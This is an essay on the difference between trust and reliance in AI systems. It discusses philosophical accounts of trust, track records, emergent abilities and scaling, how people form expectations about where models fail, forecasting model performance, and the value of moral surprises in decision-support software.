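Many philosophers distinguish trust from relying on checked outputs. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that people who trust someone make themselves vulnerable to that person and count on their good will. Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who supposedly could set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

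On Baier's account, being able to predict someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Kant's neighbours could predict his actions very well, but they only relied on him. Trust in Baier's sense also leaves room for discretion. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter do not know everything she will do that evening and would not want to specify it all. They expect that whatever she does will be for the child's good.

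Mark Ryan applied similar ideas to AI in 2020. He argued that an AI system has no feelings towards the people who use it and cannot take responsibility for what it does, so people can rely on it but should not call it trustworthy. If he is right, people can no more trust a pocket calculator than an original machine, even though calculators are predictable. His argument therefore does not support the idea that originality makes machines untrustworthy. He also worried that talk of trustworthy AI takes attention away from the people who build and use it, who can take responsibility.

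C. Thi Nguyen has a broader view of trust, in which people can also trust objects. He holds that to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber does with a rope once she is on the rock face. People have to trust many things this way because they do not have time to question everything. Whether this is wise depends on the evidence they had when they stopped questioning. A machine that often surprises people is hard to trust in this way, but that can be an advantage if the evidence was poor, because each surprise prompts them to question the machine again.

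Most practical decisions about machines are about whether to rely on them. A hospital choosing diagnostic software wants to know how often the software is wrong and on which patients, and it can find this out without deciding whether software could have good will.

### Is a record of reliability enough?

Durán and Formanek argued in 2018 that a person is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, even if the person cannot follow the computation. This view, which they call *computational reliabilism*, conflicts with the common claim that people need to understand how an AI system works before they can rely on it. Buijsman and Durán explain that reliability here means more than a high rate of correct answers. Its indicators include tests of the program against its equations and against the world, checks that small changes in the assumptions do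 not overturn the result, a history of successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

Medicine gives the view some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they were not unreasonable to do so.

Buijsman and Durán admit that the account does not specify how to combine the indicators, or how to decide which cases a model is reliable for. This gap is serious because the climate network that failed in warmer seas would have had an excellent record until then. Kawamleh, who studied this example, argued that the network failed because it did not represent the physical processes that connect the climate variables. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado set a higher standard for simulations in general. They want trust to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, and warn that without these a simulation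 may become "little more than unmoored speculation".

AlphaFold 2 suggests that a model can do without some of that theory. It predicts the shapes of almost all proteins accurately, and can even give the right shape for a single chain of haemoglobin, which in nature would never take that shape without an iron-containing molecule called haem. It has learned what folded proteins look like without learning the physics that folds them. Buijsman and Durán cite a likely reason for its success: biologists already had an essentially complete library of the structures of single protein domains, the units that make up larger proteins. Few new proteins therefore differ much from those in its training data.

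A system's record supports only limited conclusions, even when the new cases resemble the old ones. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure, so 300 successes in a row are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Equally good evidence for a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successes in a row.

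Running the same task more than once also matters. *Beyond accuracy* reports a test of twelve language models as tools for automating assessment in medical education, with three runs each. Several would have ranked among the best on a single good run, since they made no mistakes whenever they completed the task, but each of these failed completely on at least one run.

A good record is therefore enough to justify trust when there is reason to think the next case resembles the earlier ones. Understanding the system helps most when this is in doubt, because it can show which differences matter. Original outputs often raise this doubt, since they may not resemble the results in the record. A checker can avoid the problem by testing the result itself.

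### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Developers have to decide whether to build a model before it has a track record. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes an odd combination of predictability and unpredictability in language models. A model's loss, its average surprisal at the next piece of text, falls very regularly as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. The relationship is close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase reduces the loss by about the same percentage.

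A language model's loss falls regularly as the model gets larger, but particular abilities can appear much more abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. A version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. They argue that the regular fall in loss encourages companies to invest in larger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when people use those models.

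Some abilities also stay unknown after training until somebody tries the right input. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. This differs from Bedau's weak emergence. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps in ability may be a "mirage" created by how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

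If a ten-digit answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will get the whole answer right 0.1 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit, that rises to 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it rises to 60 per cent. Someone who tracked only whole answers would see accuracy stay near zero and then jump.

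*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replies that some smooth measures improve without any gain in ability. One is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so only scores below 0.75 should count as progress on the task. With measures that allow for this, the paper still finds abilities that appear only once the loss has fallen below a certain level.

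*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews the dispute and suggests that how a score relates to mastery of the task matters, not just whether the score is smooth. This seems right. A calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is of little use, so a sudden rise in fully correct answers is a real change for users. But a developer who had tracked accuracy on single digits might have predicted it.

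Smoother scores have solved only part of the problem. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) treats scores on particular tasks as still much less predictable than the loss. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a larger model may raise the probability of the right option from 30 to 40 per cent but also raise that of a tempting wrong option from 25 to 45 per cent, so that it now chooses the wrong one.

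### People's expectations about where models fail

Users cannot test a model on everything either, so they have to guess which tasks it can do. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined 32 models, including GPT-4, from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and questions about cities. They estimated how hard people would expect each question to be, and classed each answer as correct, wrong or avoiding the question.

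The models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, which should have helped users predict failures. But they also failed on some very easy ones, so there was hardly any range of tasks in which users could stop checking the answers. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Larger models with more training from human feedback gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model would have given none. People who checked the answers often missed these errors.

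"Less reliable" in the title therefore means that people found the newer models' errors harder to anticipate and avoid, not that those models were right less often. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these expectations. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again, collecting 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change what people expected about the other. When it did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes.

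Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can lead to worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. If she sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, she may give it all three kinds of question. If she asks equal numbers of each, it will get a third of them wrong.

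The researchers found a similar effect when they applied their findings to real models. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes mattered a lot, people should have used a model only for questions it was very likely to get right, but a few good answers made them overconfident about the largest models. Impressive answers can therefore mislead people about what else a model can do, which is a reason to be careful with a machine whose best work is original.

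### Can anyone forecast performance better?

Researchers have tried to replace such guesses with measurements. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) argues that the main concern should be how predictable a system is, rather than how reliable it is on a given task. An average score of 85 per cent on a test does not show which questions a model will get wrong next. Models also have "jagged" abilities, meaning they can be strong and weak in places where a person would not be. The paper compares its approach to the high jump, where nobody needs to watch an athlete who can clear two metres attempt three to know that she will fail. To predict AI performance in the same way, researchers have to measure what each task demands and what each model can do.

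*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) builds such scales for many kinds of task and uses them to predict whether a model will succeed on individual questions, including ones from new tests. These predictions are more useful than an average score because a user could give the model only the questions it will probably get right. They are also harder to make than a measurement of a jump, because an intellectual task has many demands and someone must identify the ones that matter.

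*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' success varied widely between tasks that used the same data, so a model that is good at a subject may still do badly on a particular task in it. Models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively poor guide to their success. The probabilities they gave for individual cases were usually inaccurate, but on many tasks the models were right more often when those probabilities were closer to 0 or 1. On those tasks, a user could accept only the answers with more extreme probabilities and send the rest to a person.

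*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well models can predict their own behaviour. When models had only an abstract description of what the researchers would measure, the correlation between their predictions and the results was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.19 when they also had their own past results, and to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions, which was still less than a third of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements. The improvement came from the extra information, not from any special knowledge the models had of themselves. So far, then, asking a machine whether it will surprise anyone is not much use.

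Testing the model in similar invented situations did not work well either, with a correlation of 0.14. The exception was harmful behaviour by agents, which is what people most need to predict. The correlation there was 0.56, which is still far from certainty.

Other researchers want forecasts even before a test exists. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies how well one can predict a model's score from a written description of the task. It aims to help researchers choose which tests are worth building and does not propose to replace testing.

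### Surprises that people may need

A machine that never surprises anyone may also be a problem when it helps people make moral decisions. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, argues that such systems should regularly jolt people out of "moral torpor". People rely on habits and authorities to simplify their choices. This is usually fine, but habits also make it hard to notice when a common practice is wrong. If machines take over deciding how to live, people may lose the ability to question their practices because they no longer use it.

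This argument depends on Delacroix's view that ethics is always unfinished. Someone who believes that moral questions have final answers, and that a superior intelligence could find them, might gladly leave those questions to it. Delacroix replies that people would then lose the ability to see why the questions matter.

Delacroix does not want machines to make moral decisions by themselves. One proposal is to have a machine infer people's values from their behaviour. She objects that such a machine would mostly learn to preserve the status quo, because it would probably miss the significance of a single act of civil disobedience. She also argues that people change their moral views partly through surprises that disturb deep habits, and that this is hard in the way giving up smoking is hard. A machine without such habits could change its views much more easily, and might end up with moral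 views that people could no longer understand. This is speculative, since developers could also retrain a machine whose views had drifted, but her case for caution requires only that it be possible.

Her case for welcome surprises is stronger. Suppose a court uses software to advise a judge on bail. If the advice always matches the judge's habits, it gives her no reason to question them. The software could instead show the judge a past case in which her usual rule would have kept someone in jail who proved harmless. She would not need to predict which case it would show her, but she would need to know that the case was real and relevant. If too many of the cases were irrelevant, she would soon ignore them all.

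No checker can decide whether a surprise of this kind has improved a judge's moral judgement. But the judge can study the case and still refuse to change her mind, so a bad surprise only wastes some of her time. If the software set bail by itself, a bad surprise could keep a defendant in jail for months.
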